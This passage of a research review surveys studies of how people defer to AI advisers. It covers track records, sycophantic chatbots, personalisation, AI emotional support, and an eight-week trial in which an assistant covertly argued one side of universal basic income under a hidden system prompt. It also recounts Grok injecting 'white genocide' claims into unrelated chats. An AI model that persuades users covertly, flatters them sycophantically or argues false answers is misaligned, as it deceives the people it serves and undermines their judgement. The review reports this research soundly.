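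A good record made a larger difference in conversation (46 percentage points) than for hints (19 points), but conversations persuaded more people in the first place, which left more room for a difference. A good record multiplied the odds of following the advice by about 8 in conversation and about 5 for hints, and these effects did not differ reliably (p = 0.57). A secondary analysis of confidence gave only weak evidence that conversation added anything (p = 0.049). A good record may therefore make people more likely to follow a chatbot's advice even without warmth or rapport.

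### Human advisers

In a fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues recruited American adults online and paired them with either GPT-5 or another participant, who received the same instructions to persuade. Everyone who took advice received feedback. The adviser had been right on all or half of the first four questions, and disagreed with the person again on the fifth.

An adviser's record affected deference to GPT-5 much more than deference to people. Participants followed GPT-5 in 90% of cases after a perfect record and 55% after a mixed one. They followed human advisers in 51% of cases after a perfect record and 45% after a mixed one, but that difference was not reliable.

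The researchers offer two explanations. People may expect a machine to behave consistently, so they rely more on its past answers to predict its next one. Alternatively, human advisers may have undermined their own record by explaining correct answers badly. When they argued for a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. For example, one adviser assigned a correct answer wrote that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity".

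The ratings fit the second explanation. People thought the always-right human advisers had seldom been wrong (2.8 out of 7, against 2.4 for GPT-5), but they were less willing to follow them in a real situation than to follow GPT-5 (4.3 against 5.4). Believing that an adviser was an AI seems to have mattered little. About half of those with a human adviser thought it was an AI, and they followed its advice about as often as the others did.

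### When ratings and behaviour disagree

In the second experiment, students without feedback rated the always-wrong assistant as wrong more often than the always-right one, but followed both equally. Students with feedback rated their likelihood of following the always-wrong assistant's advice in a real situation at only 2.5 out of 7, although 61% of them had just followed it.

Judging by the ratings alone, people had seen through the assistant, but this awareness did not protect them. Jones and colleagues suggest several reasons why.

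Students may have had suspicions too weak to change what they did. They may also have been confident enough to keep their own answer on a particular question, but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable in general. During the first four conversations of the second experiment, students who disagreed with the always-wrong assistant gave in 53% of the time, compared with 83% for the always-right one. They resisted many of the false answers but still followed the assistant on the next question.

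Third, the ratings may reflect what students had done. A student who had rejected two of the assistant's answers might later report that it was often wrong, without having thought it unreliable at the time. The researchers asked for ratings only after the fifth conversation, so they cannot distinguish this explanation from a weak suspicion. Asking before the fifth conversation would help, but the question could make people suspicious, as it seems to have done in the sleeper-effect experiments by Pratkanis and colleagues.

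The result also varied somewhat between experiments. In the third, students without feedback did not rate the always-wrong assistant as wrong more often, but they did rate it as less persuasive and more likely to have been instructed to mislead them. They again followed it at least as much.

### How people might notice errors without feedback

Earlier experiments found that people can sometimes judge human advisers without feedback. In one by Yaniv and Kleinberger, people estimated the dates of historical events. An adviser who dated the US constitution to 1450 would reveal a lack of knowledge even to someone unsure of the exact year. Jones and colleagues point out that a choice between two options reveals less about an adviser's knowledge, and that a chatbot can make a poor answer sound reasonable by explaining it.

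Because of how the questions were selected, students also couldn't tell whether the assistant was reliable from how often it contradicted them. Suppose a person's most confident beliefs are right 90% of the time. An always-right assistant would contradict 10% of them and an always-wrong one 90%, so the person could soon tell the two apart. In the first two experiments, half of the confident answers chosen for the first four conversations were wrong, so the always-right and always-wrong assistants each contradicted the student exactly twice.

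This was deliberate, and it suits some real situations. Students were wrong on 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence, so confidence is a poor guide to accuracy on questions like these. But this choice means the experiments tested people who could not use their own knowledge to judge the assistant. Many users know more than these participants did about at least some of the topics they discuss with a chatbot.

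Participants in the experiments in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) had more knowledge to draw on. They earned money for correct answers on a ten-question quiz. One question asked which famous painting Edvard Munch made, and the choices were *The Scream* and an invented title. Participants working alone answered 70% of the questions correctly. Others chatted about each question with either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for persuading them. For each question, the researchers randomly told the AI or human persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Participants knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

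Claude persuaded people more often than the paid humans did. Quiz takers chose its answer 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders, and the gap was larger for wrong answers (45.7% against 35.4%). But its advantage shrank during the quiz. Claude's success in arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points with each question, or roughly 14 points from the first question to the last, while its success in arguing for right answers did not fall reliably. Human persuaders did about as well at the end as at the start.

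Liu and colleagues then looked at what people did after clearly resisting a false argument, meaning they kept at least 80% confidence in the correct answer. The share of answers on which people went along with Claude dropped from 72.6% to 60.5%. In a second study, with DeepSeek v3, it dropped from 67.0% to 57.4%. With human persuaders, it barely changed (60.0% and 59.1%).

This analysis was exploratory, and resistance was not randomly assigned. Knowledgeable or sceptical quiz takers are more likely to resist both one false argument and the next, which could produce a drop even if nobody learned anything. There was no such drop with human persuaders, so this is less likely to be the whole explanation. Style may also have contributed, because the models repeated rhetorical patterns more than people did, and quiz takers may have come to recognise them as persuasion tactics. However, this doesn't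 readily explain why Claude lost influence mainly when it argued for wrong answers.

#### Why the two sets of results differ

Jones and colleagues found that people who received no feedback kept following an assistant even though they had often resisted its false answers. But Liu and colleagues found that people who had resisted a model became harder to persuade. Several differences between the studies' designs could explain why the results differ.

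| Feature | Jones and colleagues, second experiment | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without help | 49% | 70% |
| Reward for correct answers | None | Money |
| Questions discussed | 5 | 10 |
| Assistant's earlier answers | All right, half right or all wrong | A random mix of right and wrong |
| Last question | One the person was unsure about | Any |

The difference in knowledge seems to matter most. A quiz taker who knows that Munch painted *The Scream* can tell that the model is wrong without being told. Money may have helped by giving people a reason to remember the lie and act on it. The paper's main text does not specify whether quiz takers also saw the correct answers as they went along. If they did, their growing resistance would match the result of the first experiment by Jones and colleagues.

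The type of later question also matters. Jones and colleagues ended with a question that students were unsure about and had little but the assistant to rely on. Liu and colleagues averaged over all the later questions, including some that people could answer themselves. Someone might become more willing to contradict a chatbot about famous paintings and still accept what it says about their pension. To test this, researchers could let people catch a model making an obvious error, then record whether they follow its advice on a question they cannot judge.

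After resisting a false argument, people became more careful, but most of their deference remained. They still went along with Claude on about 60% of later questions.

### Whether people check the answer

Outside the laboratory, people can get their own feedback by looking an answer up. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, studied when people do this. They gave 199 participants six four-option factual questions, along with answers from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. Three of the answers were right and three were wrong. Participants could search the web or consult other AI tools, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. The chatbot was either neutral or warm. The warm version used emojis and began each answer by calling the question "amazing".

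People checked the chatbot's answers mostly out of habit. 82 people opened ordinary websites for all six questions, while 63 never did. People were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong. Those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to consult other sources, but they rated their trust only after the quiz, so their trust may partly result from not checking.

Warmth did not change how often people checked, but it roughly doubled the odds that they agreed with the chatbot's wrong answers (p = 0.03). The researchers suggest that warmth nudges people towards the chatbot when sources conflict and they are unsure. However, the estimated effect for right answers was almost as large (1.9 times the odds, p = 0.06), so a general rise in agreement would explain the data about as well. The finding is tentative because the effect was smaller and not statistically significant when all the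 answers were combined.

In the flood-barrier experiment by the same researchers, a warm tone used alone made an assistant less persuasive, but that assistant was arguing against expert advice. The assistant in this experiment answered factual questions. People may be less suspicious of friendliness when an assistant does not seem to be arguing for anything.

The study also offers a small test of whether one answer affects deference to the next. Whether the chatbot was right on the first question made no reliable difference to how often people agreed with it across the quiz, although 72% of participants opened at least one outside page. People who look answers up may not revise their view of the assistant, because they may find the wrong page or correct one answer without considering what the error implies about the others.

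People willing to install a tracking extension may be unusual, and there were only six questions. But the results suggest measuring whether people check what an assistant tells them as well as how much they trust it, because two people who trust it equally can face very different risks if only one of them checks.

### Deference that starts high

Jones and colleagues found that students deferred to the assistant at a high rate from the beginning, although they had expected students to distrust it until it proved accurate. In the fourth experiment, 83% of people adopted GPT-5's answer the first time it contradicted them, compared with 50% for a human adviser. After four correct answers, the figure for GPT-5 was 90%, which was not reliably higher than the initial 83%. The researchers conclude that people tend to start with high trust in these models and lose it when they see errors, with little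 evidence that trust grows.

Deference may have grown more than this implies, because the planned comparison favoured the first question. Advisers argued for the true answer in about 80% of the conversations about that question but in only half of the final ones. When the researchers later compared conversations in which truth did not depend on the adviser's record, deference to GPT-5 rose from 74% to 90% (p = 0.04), although a version with more data was less conclusive (p = 0.10).

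The third experiment supports the same conclusion. An assistant gave both groups of students four correct answers, then a false fifth one. Of the students who had received feedback confirming the first four, 67% followed the false answer, compared with 38% of those who had received no feedback. The paper does not test this difference, but a rough calculation suggests it is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01). Confirmed successes can apparently raise deference when it is not already high. In the first two experiments, it was so high that a similar increase would have been hard to detect.

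How much people defer at first may depend on the setting. The students had no financial reason to be careful, the topics were unlikely to stir strong feelings, and the researchers introduced the model as an adviser. People might start out warier with a chatbot that raises a political or moral question. The fourth experiment had no group without feedback, so the finding that people keep following an assistant that is always wrong comes only from students at one American university. All five conversations took place in a single session, so they cannot show how deference develops over weeks of use.

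When people already defer to an assistant often, a test that finds no rise in trust after a conversation does not show that their deference is harmless, because they may have deferred too much before the conversation began. Suppose people follow an assistant on 80% of the questions they cannot judge for themselves, both before and after a conversation. If the assistant is wrong on 5% of those questions and people follow its right and wrong answers equally often, they will adopt 4 wrong answers for every 100 questions. If it is wrong on 30%, they will adopt 24. The test would show no change in trust in either case.

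## Trials lasting days or weeks

People who use an assistant every day may come to see it differently from people who use it once in an experiment. To test this, researchers have brought the same participants back to the same AI over days or weeks and questioned them each time. Most of these trials concern personal advice or emotional support, so the AI was not trying to change anyone's mind on a chosen topic. They can show whether closeness, trust and reliance change with use. Such changes matter for persuasion only if they carry over to conversations in which the AI argues for something.

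### How views of the assistant change

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind trial in which 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Each day had a different topic, such as what makes a relationship healthy, how to set boundaries or how to repair strained relationships.

The researchers tested personalisation, or adapting a model's replies to information about the user. They randomly assigned participants to one of three versions of the chatbot. The control version kept no information from one day to the next. The memory version received summaries of the participant's earlier conversations. The survey version received a profile based on a questionnaire about the participant's character, values, recent life events and hobbies.

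After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot. They rated closeness by choosing one of seven pictures in which two circles, representing themselves and the AI, overlapped to different degrees. The table gives the average change from one session to the next in the control version. The scales differ, so the rows are not directly comparable.

| Rating | Change per session |
|---|---|
| Closeness to the AI | +0.15 |
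| Competence | +0.14 |
| Usefulness | +0.14 |
| Conversation felt intimate or deep | +0.11 |
| "I would act on the advice" | +0.08 |
| Appropriateness of its behaviour | 0.00 |

All the increases are statistically significant. Closeness rose by about 0.6 points on the seven-point scale over the five days. The researchers report this as 0.19 standard deviations per session, but they divided by the day-to-day variation within one person's ratings, which is smaller than the variation between people. The whole five-day rise was about a third of the standard deviation between people, based on a rough calculation from the published standard errors.

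Personalisation made almost no difference to these trends. It also had no reliable effect on how friendly or creepy the chatbot seemed, how much people regretted sharing information, or how capable they felt of solving their own problems. Participants did notice it, rating both personalised versions as much more tailored to them than the control (d = 0.67 for memory and 0.79 for survey). Personal details therefore seem to affect how people see a chatbot less than the researchers expected, much as tailored arguments added little to persuasion in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

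In an exploratory analysis, the researchers used a language model to count personal disclosures in the participants' messages. The count grew by about 0.25 per session in the memory version and 0.16 in the control version, although both groups rated their conversations as equally intimate. The difference in the average count fell just short of significance (p = 0.052).

The reason closeness and perceived competence rose is less clear. Everyone used a chatbot, so the rise could come from using it, from answering the same questions five times, or from the changing topics. If everyone took the topics in the same order, a more personal topic on a later day would raise ratings of intimacy by itself. The analysis also covers only people who completed all five sessions, although fewer than 10% of those who started dropped out. Ratings of appropriateness stayed flat, which is some evidence that people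 weren't giving higher marks each time out of habit, unless those ratings were already near the top.

A rise in perceived competence also does not mean that trust was calibrated to the system's accuracy. Jones and colleagues cite several experiments in which people relied more on systems they had seen perform accurately, but someone who gets advice about a strained friendship will rarely know by the next day whether it was good.

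#### Twelve conversations over three weeks

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues, reports a longer trial in which fewer ratings rose. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. People in the AI groups had 12 conversations about personal matters. Many of the suggested topics involved a questionable decision, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The sycophantic version affirmed the user's views, the neutral version offered several perspectives without taking a side, and the challenging version questioned the user's reasoning. No version had access to earlier conversations.

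Participants felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic and neutral versions, and the increase was steeper with the sycophantic one. No other rating taken after each session rose, including how helpful participants found the conversation and whether they intended to act on the advice. The sycophantic group was more willing to act on the advice than other participants throughout, which fits the single-conversation experiments by Cheng and colleagues.

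Stated willingness to follow advice rose slightly in the DeepMind trial, by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale over five days, but stayed flat or fell slightly over three weeks in the other trial. The two trials used different models, topics and spacing of sessions. Repeated use does not seem to raise willingness to follow advice in every setting.

### Whether people follow more of its advice

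The DeepMind trial found clear differences in willingness to follow advice only on the first day, when people were less willing to act on the advice of the memory version (by 0.34 points out of 7) and the survey version (by 0.39) than on that of the control version. The memory version had nothing to remember that day and differed from the control version only in its instructions, so its lower rating must come from those instructions, not from people finding it intrusive for a chatbot to know about them so early. The instructions may also explain much of the survey version's lower rating. Willingness rose slightly faster with the survey version, which would have halved its gap by the fifth day.

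These are statements of intention. To observe deference directly, Akbulut and colleagues ended the trial with a task unrelated to relationships. Participants had to list up to 20 physically possible uses for a paperclip. They expected to earn 10 cents for each valid use and another $2 if every use on their list was valid. They could open a window with 20 suggestions from an AI assistant and copy as many as they liked. Ten were plausible, such as resetting a router or changing a SIM card, and the other ten were deliberately impossible, such as slicing loaves of bread or extending a wifi signal. The researchers measured over-reliance by how many of the impossible suggestions each person submitted.

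On average, people who had used the memory version submitted 0.12 more impossible suggestions than the control group, and those who had used the survey version submitted 0.17 more. Neither difference is statistically significant. By a rough calculation, the 95% confidence intervals are −0.3 to +0.5 and −0.2 to +0.6, so personalisation is unlikely to have added much more than half a suggestion out of ten. The memory group also accepted 0.48 more of the plausible suggestions (p = 0.027), but the researchers had not planned this comparison and did not correct it for the number of tests they ran.

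This task comes closer than any rating to measuring whether a conversation changes how people treat advice on unrelated matters. But a few of the supposedly impossible uses are debatable, since a magnetised steel paperclip can serve as a compass needle. Participants also may not have seen the assistant in the suggestion window as the chatbot they had been talking to. More importantly, everyone took the test only once, after five days of conversations. The results show that three versions of a chatbot led to similar deference, but not whether deference changed during the trial.

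### Turning to an AI instead of other people

An assistant may also change how people feel about asking others for advice. Before and after the five days, DeepMind's participants rated how comfortable they would be consulting a friend, an acquaintance, an expert such as a therapist, and a chatbot. Afterwards, the control group was more comfortable with the chatbot than with any of the humans. Adjusted for the earlier ratings, the chatbot's score on the seven-point scale was 0.62 points higher than that of friends, 0.66 higher than that of experts and 1.26 higher than that of acquaintances.

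The researchers report that the control and memory groups became less comfortable with human advisers, while the survey group remained as comfortable with friends and experts as before. The chatbot's lead over experts was 0.30 points smaller in the survey group than in the control group, a statistically significant difference. Its lead over friends was 0.25 points smaller, which was not significant. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that a chatbot working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine and so replaces human advisers less easily.

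The fall in comfort with people has other possible causes. Participants spent five days thinking about their relationships, including ones that drained them, which could make friends seem less appealing as advisers even without a chatbot. Ratings of the chatbot are even harder to compare over time because the question changed. The first survey asked about "an AI chatbot" such as ChatGPT or Gemini, and the last asked about the chatbot the person had just used for five days.

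After the trial, participants also found it more acceptable for people to share intimate information with AI, have friendships with it, and seek emotional support or advice from it. The largest increase was for sharing intimate information (0.74 points) and the smallest was for seeking advice (0.17). These results also come only from before-and-after comparisons.

#### Sycophancy and satisfaction with other people

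Ibrahim and colleagues made a stronger comparison, between people who used different kinds of AI for the same length of time. Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their assigned AI and from close friends and family. They preferred friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group (d = 0.19). The difference appeared early and persisted for all three weeks, which suggests the first few conversations produced most of it.

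People in the sycophantic group were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, rating them 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (d = 0.20). The sycophantic AI may have lowered satisfaction, the neutral AI may have raised it, or both. The no-AI group can't serve as a baseline because the researchers tracked social satisfaction during the trial, and that group completed only the first and last surveys.

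Most of the other social outcomes showed no effect. Compared with the neutral group, the sycophantic group spent about as much time with other people (d = −0.03), felt about as understood by other people (d = −0.08), and showed about as much intellectual humility, meaning willingness to accept that they might be wrong (d = 0.01). They were no more likely to rate themselves above the average person (d = 0.06). In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with sycophantic AI did not increase how much participants blamed the other person in a conflict. This makes it less likely that the AI reduced satisfaction by turning people against their friends.

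The researchers think that being easily understood by an AI changes what people expect from others. In another single-conversation experiment, 592 people discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic or neutral AI and then imagined discussing it with someone close to them. Those who had talked to the sycophantic AI expected that making that person understand would take more effort (d = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already discussed the matter enough (d = 0.26). If these reactions led people to skip conversations, they should eventually spend less time with others, but the three-week trial found no sign of this.

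#### Choosing AI again

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested whether receiving support from an AI makes people want it again. In two experiments, people described a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then assigned them a partner at random and told them which kind it was. They instructed both kinds of partner to be supportive. The analysis covers 944 people, who talked to GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 or a human stranger for five minutes.

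When asked whom they would choose next time, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The pattern held among people who had originally wanted a human. Talking to an AI instead of a stranger multiplied this group's odds of choosing an AI next time by about 3.4, according to a rough calculation from the published regression.

Shi and colleagues conclude that talking to an AI increases willingness to choose it again, but most of the gap between the groups seems to come from people who talked to a stranger and became more willing to do so again. Based on the published group sizes, about 68% of the people assigned to an AI had wanted one beforehand, and that share rose by only about 2 points. Among those assigned to a person, the share who wanted an AI fell from about 62% to 45.5%. The first question offered "another participant"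 and the second "a human stranger", which may not be quite equivalent, and every group had a conversation. Still, the results are consistent with people growing more comfortable with whichever kind of partner they have just met. Participants also rated their human partners as much less judgemental than they had expected.

After talking with the AI, people raised their ratings of how emotionally supportive an AI would be by 1.07 points out of 7. Those who had wanted a human ended up with about the same view of AI support as people who had chosen an AI held at the start. Yet they did not reliably rate their conversation with the AI as more empathic or enjoyable than others rated conversations with strangers. Only people who had chosen an AI and received one gave it clearly better ratings, although an automated analysis found its replies equally empathic in both groups.

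To see whether preferences shift over a longer period, Shi and colleagues used data from a 28-day trial conducted with OpenAI. Participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choosing. At the start and end, participants ticked whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and they could tick both AI and humans.

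| Conversation topics | Chose AI, first day → last day | Chose a human, first day → last day |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

According to the paper's abstract, preferences shifted only when conversations turned personal, but preference for AI also rose by 9.5 points in the open-ended group. The researchers classified fewer than 10% of that group's conversations as emotional support, compared with 43% in the personal group. Ordinary use of a general assistant may therefore make it more attractive as a confidant. Preference for humans fell significantly more in the personal group than in the non-personal group, but the smaller fall in the open-ended group could be due to chance.

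Participants in the non-personal group also used ChatGPT daily for a month and answered the same questions twice, but their preferences barely changed. Passing time, repeated questions and familiarity with the product therefore cannot explain the shift in the other groups.

Dropout is a more serious concern. The final analysis covers 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled. On the first day, the personal group was already 11 points more favourable to AI than the non-personal group. If the groups were about equal in size, random assignment alone would produce a gap this large only about once in a thousand trials. People who disliked discussing personal matters with an AI may have dropped out of the personal group, leaving it with fewer sceptics. The researchers adjusted for first-day preferences, but those who stayed may also have been more open to changing their minds.

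*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), an essay that uses the same data, argues that emotional support from AI is path-dependent, meaning that one experience of it makes the next more likely. The trial supports this for stated preferences, but it did not record whether participants went on to confide in friends less often. The essay proposes that regulators look at how a person's reliance on AI develops over time as well as at individual conversations.

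### Repeated conversations on contested topics

The Talk2AI project at the University of Trento comes closer to studying persuasion. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) describes data from 770 Italian adults who each had four weekly conversations with a single model from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek or Mistral. Each person discussed the same topic throughout, which was climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. After every conversation, participants rated from 1 to 100 how convinced they were of their initial arguments, how much the conversation had changed their opinion, and how human the AI seemed. They also divided an imaginary €100 between themselves and a relevant charity.

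The researchers did not tell the models which side to take. Through hidden instructions, they asked the model in the first message to point out fallacies in the person's arguments, and in later messages to be brief and keep to the subject. The conversations therefore had no common target attitude, so a climate sceptic and a climate activist could both report that the AI had changed their opinion, in opposite directions.

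*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) found that conviction mostly stayed near where it started, and people who began highly convinced rarely became much less so. Self-reported opinion change and perceived humanness varied more from week to week. The researchers conclude that repeated conversations affect people's impressions of being influenced more readily than their firm beliefs.

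Stable conviction is weaker evidence of resistance than it appears. Participants first rated their conviction after the first conversation, so the baseline already included any effect of that conversation. If someone's conviction dropped from 90 to 75 on the first day and then stayed there, the data would show only four ratings of 75.

Trust in AI was among the strongest predictors of how much people felt the AI had changed their opinion and how human it seemed. The researchers measured trust before each conversation but did not randomly assign it. Agreeing with any of the trust questions also meant more trust, so people who tend to choose high numbers would score high on both trust and opinion change. These correlations don't justify the word "only" in the paper's title.

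Whether trust changed over the four weeks is the more useful question for secondary outcomes, and the project collected the data to answer it. Participants completed the same eight-question trust scale before each of the four conversations, and statistical checks indicated that the scale measured the same thing each week. However, Carrillo and colleagues treat trust as a stable trait that predicts other answers, and do not report how it changed. Even a rise would be hard to attribute to the conversations, because everyone talked to an AI and only 770 of the 2,644 people who registered are in the final data. Those who lost trust may have been more likely to stop.

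### What the comparison groups can rule out

Each trial's comparison groups determine which of these changes researchers can attribute to the AI.

| Trial | Groups compared | What the comparison can show | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five days of relationship advice | Three versions of a chatbot | Effects of personalisation | Whether using the chatbot caused the rises in closeness and competence |
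| Three weeks of personal advice | Three kinds of AI, plus a no-AI group in the first and last surveys | Effects of sycophancy compared with neutral or challenging AI | Whether AI use itself changed satisfaction with other people |
| Five-minute support chats | AI or a human stranger | How one partner affects later choices compared with the other | Which partner changed preferences more, and for how long |
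| 28 days with ChatGPT | Three kinds of topic | Effects of topic among people who all used AI daily | How far dropout affected the result, and whether behaviour changed |
| Four weekly conversations in Talk2AI | Four models and three topics | Differences between models or topics | Whether the conversations changed conviction or trust |

A single-session experiment shows why a comparison group without AI is useful. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that people rated an AI adviser as far more trustworthy than a human one (d = 0.92). But people who talked to either adviser gave about as much real money to charity as people who received no advice.

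In a longer trial, a control group that does nothing is not always enough. In the three-week trial, people in the AI groups spent 12 sessions thinking about personal problems, while the no-AI group had no task between surveys, so a difference between them could come from the AI or from the thinking. For example, if satisfaction with friends fell by 0.4 points among people who discussed their relationships with a chatbot, by 0.3 points among people who wrote about the same topics in a diary, and not at all among people who did nothing, the chatbot would account for only 0.1 points of the fall. A diary group would be easy to add to a trial of this kind.

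### From advice to persuasion

Only Talk2AI involved contested public topics, and even there the AI had no side to argue. The other trials measured how people respond to an AI that helps or comforts them. There are good reasons to doubt that these results transfer directly to persuasion. People may trust an assistant with a family quarrel but become suspicious if they recognise that it is trying to persuade them about immigration, as the persuasion knowledge research described earlier predicts. The trials also measured closeness, understanding and preference more often than whether people believed what the AI told them.

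The three-week trial came closest to showing a change in belief. Its participants rated how certain they were of their own views. Those who used the sycophantic AI were more certain than those who used the challenging one, but no more certain than those who used the neutral one, which gave balanced replies.

Advice and support could still affect persuasion by changing how many people an AI reaches. In the personal group of the 28-day trial, the share of people who would take a personal problem to an AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2%. If people acted on that preference, the AI would have about 37% more users for such conversations. If it still shifted each user's opinion by the same amount, its total influence would grow by over a third, but it would score no higher on a standard test of persuasiveness.

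People who consult friends less hear fewer objections. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that friends and relatives can correct a judgement that an AI has distorted. The evidence on whether AI weakens this protection is mixed. People in the 28-day trial became less inclined to confide in humans, but those in the three-week trial spent as much time with others as before.

Both effects can occur even if people don't come to trust any particular answer more. To test whether familiarity also makes an AI's arguments more convincing, researchers need to follow people who use an assistant for everyday tasks while it promotes a position, as one team did in an eight-week field experiment.

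## Covert persuasion in everyday use: an eight-week field experiment

An AI company can give its chatbot a system prompt, standing instructions that users normally don't see. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something subtler, an assistant that helped people with everyday tasks for eight weeks and argued against their view of one economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The researchers measured people's opinions of both the policy and the assistant.

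### How the trial worked

The researchers emailed registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 people enrolled. They built an assistant with web search, file uploads and voice to stand in for ChatGPT or a similar product. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 by default, and users could switch to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. For the first four weeks, participants got used to it through paid weekly tasks such as planning a trip or looking up economic data. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 active participants to three groups.

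| Group | People | Assistant during the eight weeks | Chat in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert | 1,422 | Hidden instruction to argue against the person's view | About autumn |
| Control | 1,106 | No such instruction | About autumn |
| Single conversation | 632 | No such instruction | Openly argued against the person's view |

The policy was universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone, whether or not they work. The assistant gave supporters arguments against it and opponents arguments for it. The researchers chose UBI because few Americans have settled views on it and it is relevant to ordinary conversations about jobs, money and automation. Under the hidden instruction, the model was to add one or two sentences about UBI, at most once per conversation and only where they fitted. To keep people using the assistant, the researchers paid all participants $4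 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

In each group, 81% of people took the final survey. They answered three questions about UBI, chatted with a model inside the survey, and answered the same questions again. The first set of answers shows the effect of the eight weeks, and the second shows the effect of the open conversation. The control and single-conversation groups had used the same assistant until then, so the researchers combined them to measure the covert assistant's effect on opinion.

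### The effect on the target attitude

Eight weeks of using the covert assistant moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations towards the side it argued (95% confidence interval 0.000 to 0.069). One open conversation moved it by 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41). On the five-point scale, these are shifts of 0.05 and 0.49 points. In a hypothetical vote on paying every adult $1,500 a month, the covert assistant would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point, with an interval that includes zero. The open conversation would have changed it by 21 percentage points.

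The covert effect is statistically significant (p = 0.025) only by a one-sided test, which detects movement only in the predicted direction. The researchers had planned this test in advance, but the more common two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.05. Surveys during the eight weeks found no reliable effect in any week and no sign that the effect was growing.

One reason for the small effect is that the subject rarely came up. People in the covert group had about 65 conversations each, and the assistant mentioned UBI in roughly 3.4% of them. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen a mention. The researchers then gave all three groups an economics news story and suggested economic topics for conversation, which raised the share to 60% by the end of the study.

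The rarity of covert mentions only partly explains why the hidden instruction had a smaller effect than the open conversation. Among people who took the final survey, the instruction raised by 51 percentage points the share who had heard the assistant argue its assigned side. If the instruction affected only those people, its effect on them was about 0.034/0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations, which is still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Covert mentions were also short. The sentences that named UBI totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat.

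The comparison is uneven because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, but many covert mentions were days or weeks old by the final survey. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, more than half of the effect on opinion had disappeared after a month. Among people who had conversations where UBI could naturally come up within the last 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.10 standard deviations, about three times the overall figure. This is only weak evidence that the effect had faded in others, because the groups differed in what they chose to discuss.

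A pilot during the first four weeks supports this explanation. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which had hidden instructions either to stress the benefits for mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations. The effect fell to 0.10 three weeks later and to 0.03, too small to detect, after about nine weeks. A hidden instruction can therefore change minds when people discuss the subject at length, but much of the change may not last.

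### What people thought of the assistant

The covert assistant changed some opinions of itself by more than it changed opinions of UBI.

| Outcome | Difference from comparison group | 95% confidence interval | Comparison group | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target attitude | +0.034 SD | 0.000 to 0.069 | Control and single conversation | 2,566 |
| Seemed to be trying to persuade | +0.128 SD | 0.038 to 0.218 | Control | 2,052 |
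| Felt biased | +0.120 SD | 0.033 to 0.207 | Control | 2,052 |
| Would recommend it to a friend | −0.113 SD | −0.194 to −0.032 | Control | 2,052 |
| Would keep using it | −0.113 SD | −0.195 to −0.032 | Control | 2,052 |
| Trust in the assistant | +0.026 SD | −0.035 to 0.087 | Control and single conversation | 2,565 |
| Messages sent | −4.0 messages | −14.5 to 6.5 | Control and single conversation | 3,160 |

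The four changes in ratings are more than three times as large as the change in the target attitude, but still small. Willingness to keep using the assistant fell by 0.14 points on a five-point scale, equivalent to one person in seven answering one step lower. The shift on universal basic income is equivalent to one person in twenty moving one step.

The ratings are also less precise. In a rough calculation that treats the estimates as independent, the gap between perceived persuasion and the target attitude falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). The researchers added the rating questions to their plan late in the trial, before the final survey opened, and describe the results as exploratory. After correction for nine comparisons, all four differences had p-values of 0.049. On a combined score of all eight rating questions, the covert group was 0.08 standard deviations less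 favourable, which narrowly missed significance (p = 0.052). Another trial should confirm these effects before anyone relies on their exact size.

All these figures are averages over everyone in the covert group, including the 40% who never saw a mention of UBI. If the other 60% account for the whole change, their sense that the assistant was trying to persuade them rose by about 0.21 standard deviations, and their willingness to keep using it fell by about 0.19. But the hidden instruction could also have affected answers about the economy that never named UBI, so some of the change may have come from the 40%.

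#### Why trust and use did not change

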